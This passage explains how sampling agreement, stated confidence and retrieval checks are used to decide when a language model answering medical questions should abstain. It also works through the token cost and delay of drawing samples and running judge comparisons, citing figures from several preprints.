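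A second signal is most useful when the samples are unanimous. In the invented set, votes cannot separate the six unanimous errors from the 84 unanimous correct answers. Stated confidence might, if the model states lower confidence when it is wrong. That has to be tested on labelled questions, because a model can also state high confidence in an error it repeats.

Wang, Wang and Yang tested a check on unanimous answers that requires more computation. The model writes search queries for evidence against its answer, then answers eight more times with the retrieved documents in the prompt. Across their tests, the model abandoned wrong answers 14.0% to 26.5% of the time and correct ones 3.3% to 5.5% of the time. Using this check and a measure of whether the samples gave compatible reasons, the system answered 55.3% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong, under a guaranteed limit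 of 15%. The error rate on all unanimous MedQA questions was 13.4%, so the system reduced selective risk by about a third but withheld nearly half of the answers.

### What does each question cost?

Suppose the system draws $n$ samples at a price of $c_g$ each and makes $J$ comparisons at a price of $c_j$ each. The cost per question is then

$$C=n\,c_g+J\,c_j.$$

When a prompted language model judges whether answers are equivalent, the comparisons can cost more than the samples. In a 2025 preprint, Wienholt and colleagues report costs for GPT-4o at an average price of $10 per million tokens. For each question, the 15 samples cost about $0.11, and checking every pair in both directions took $15\times14=210$ calls and cost about $0.61. Judging made up 85% of the $0.72 total.

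If all 15 samples agreed, comparing each new sample with only one member of each cluster would take 28 calls, and the total would fall to about $0.19 at the same price per call. A small NLI model would make each comparison far cheaper, if it judged medical answers well enough.

Delay depends on how many calls the system can run at the same time. One GPT-4o call took about three seconds on average. All the samples can run in parallel, and then all the comparisons, so the whole process took about six seconds. The 225 calls would take more than 11 minutes if run one after another. Comparing samples with one member of each cluster reduces the number of calls but increases the wait, because the system has to place each sample in a cluster before it can compare the next. Adaptive sampling also increases the wait, because it saves samples by checking earlier answers before drawing more.

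The price per question also understates the price per answer shown, because questions that end in abstention still cost money to process. With GPT-4o and the stricter cut-off, processing all 706 questions would cost about $508, or $1.52 for each of the 334 answers shown and $1.94 for each of the 262 errors prevented. The radiologist's time is probably a larger expense. A radiologist would have to answer the other 372 questions, 110 of which the model had answered correctly. At two minutes each, that would take more than 12 hours. The radiologist would also have to check the answers shown, because 23.7% of them were wrong, and the preprint advises against acting on any output without such a check in safety-critical use.

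Reasoning models make sampling expensive again. A short factual answer may take 50 tokens, but a reasoning model can write thousands before it gives the same answer, and it starts over for each sample. The vote uses only the final answers, yet the developer pays for all the reasoning. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample. At $10 per million tokens, eight samples of that length would cost $4.80 and two would cost $1.20. Even if the samples run in parallel, the developer has to wait for the longest one. On the science and technology tasks, their combined score from two samples had an AUROC of 0.802, compared with 0.755 for a vote among eight samples, at about a quarter of the cost.

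Shorter reasoning can also save tokens. Del and colleagues found that, for the same total number of tokens, gpt-oss-20b's vote share ranked answers markedly better with brief reasoning than with long reasoning. But brief reasoning may also make more answers wrong, which AUROC does not measure. Developers should therefore compare the two settings by selective risk at the same coverage and number of tokens.

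Hobelsberger and colleagues tested requesting all five samples in one call instead of five, which saves money without changing the reasoning. On TriviaQA the AUROC of sample similarity was 0.793 either way, and on SQuAD it was 0.739 with one call and 0.758 with five. A single call avoids sending the same prompt five times, which saves the most when the prompt includes a long document. The developer still pays for every token in the five answers.
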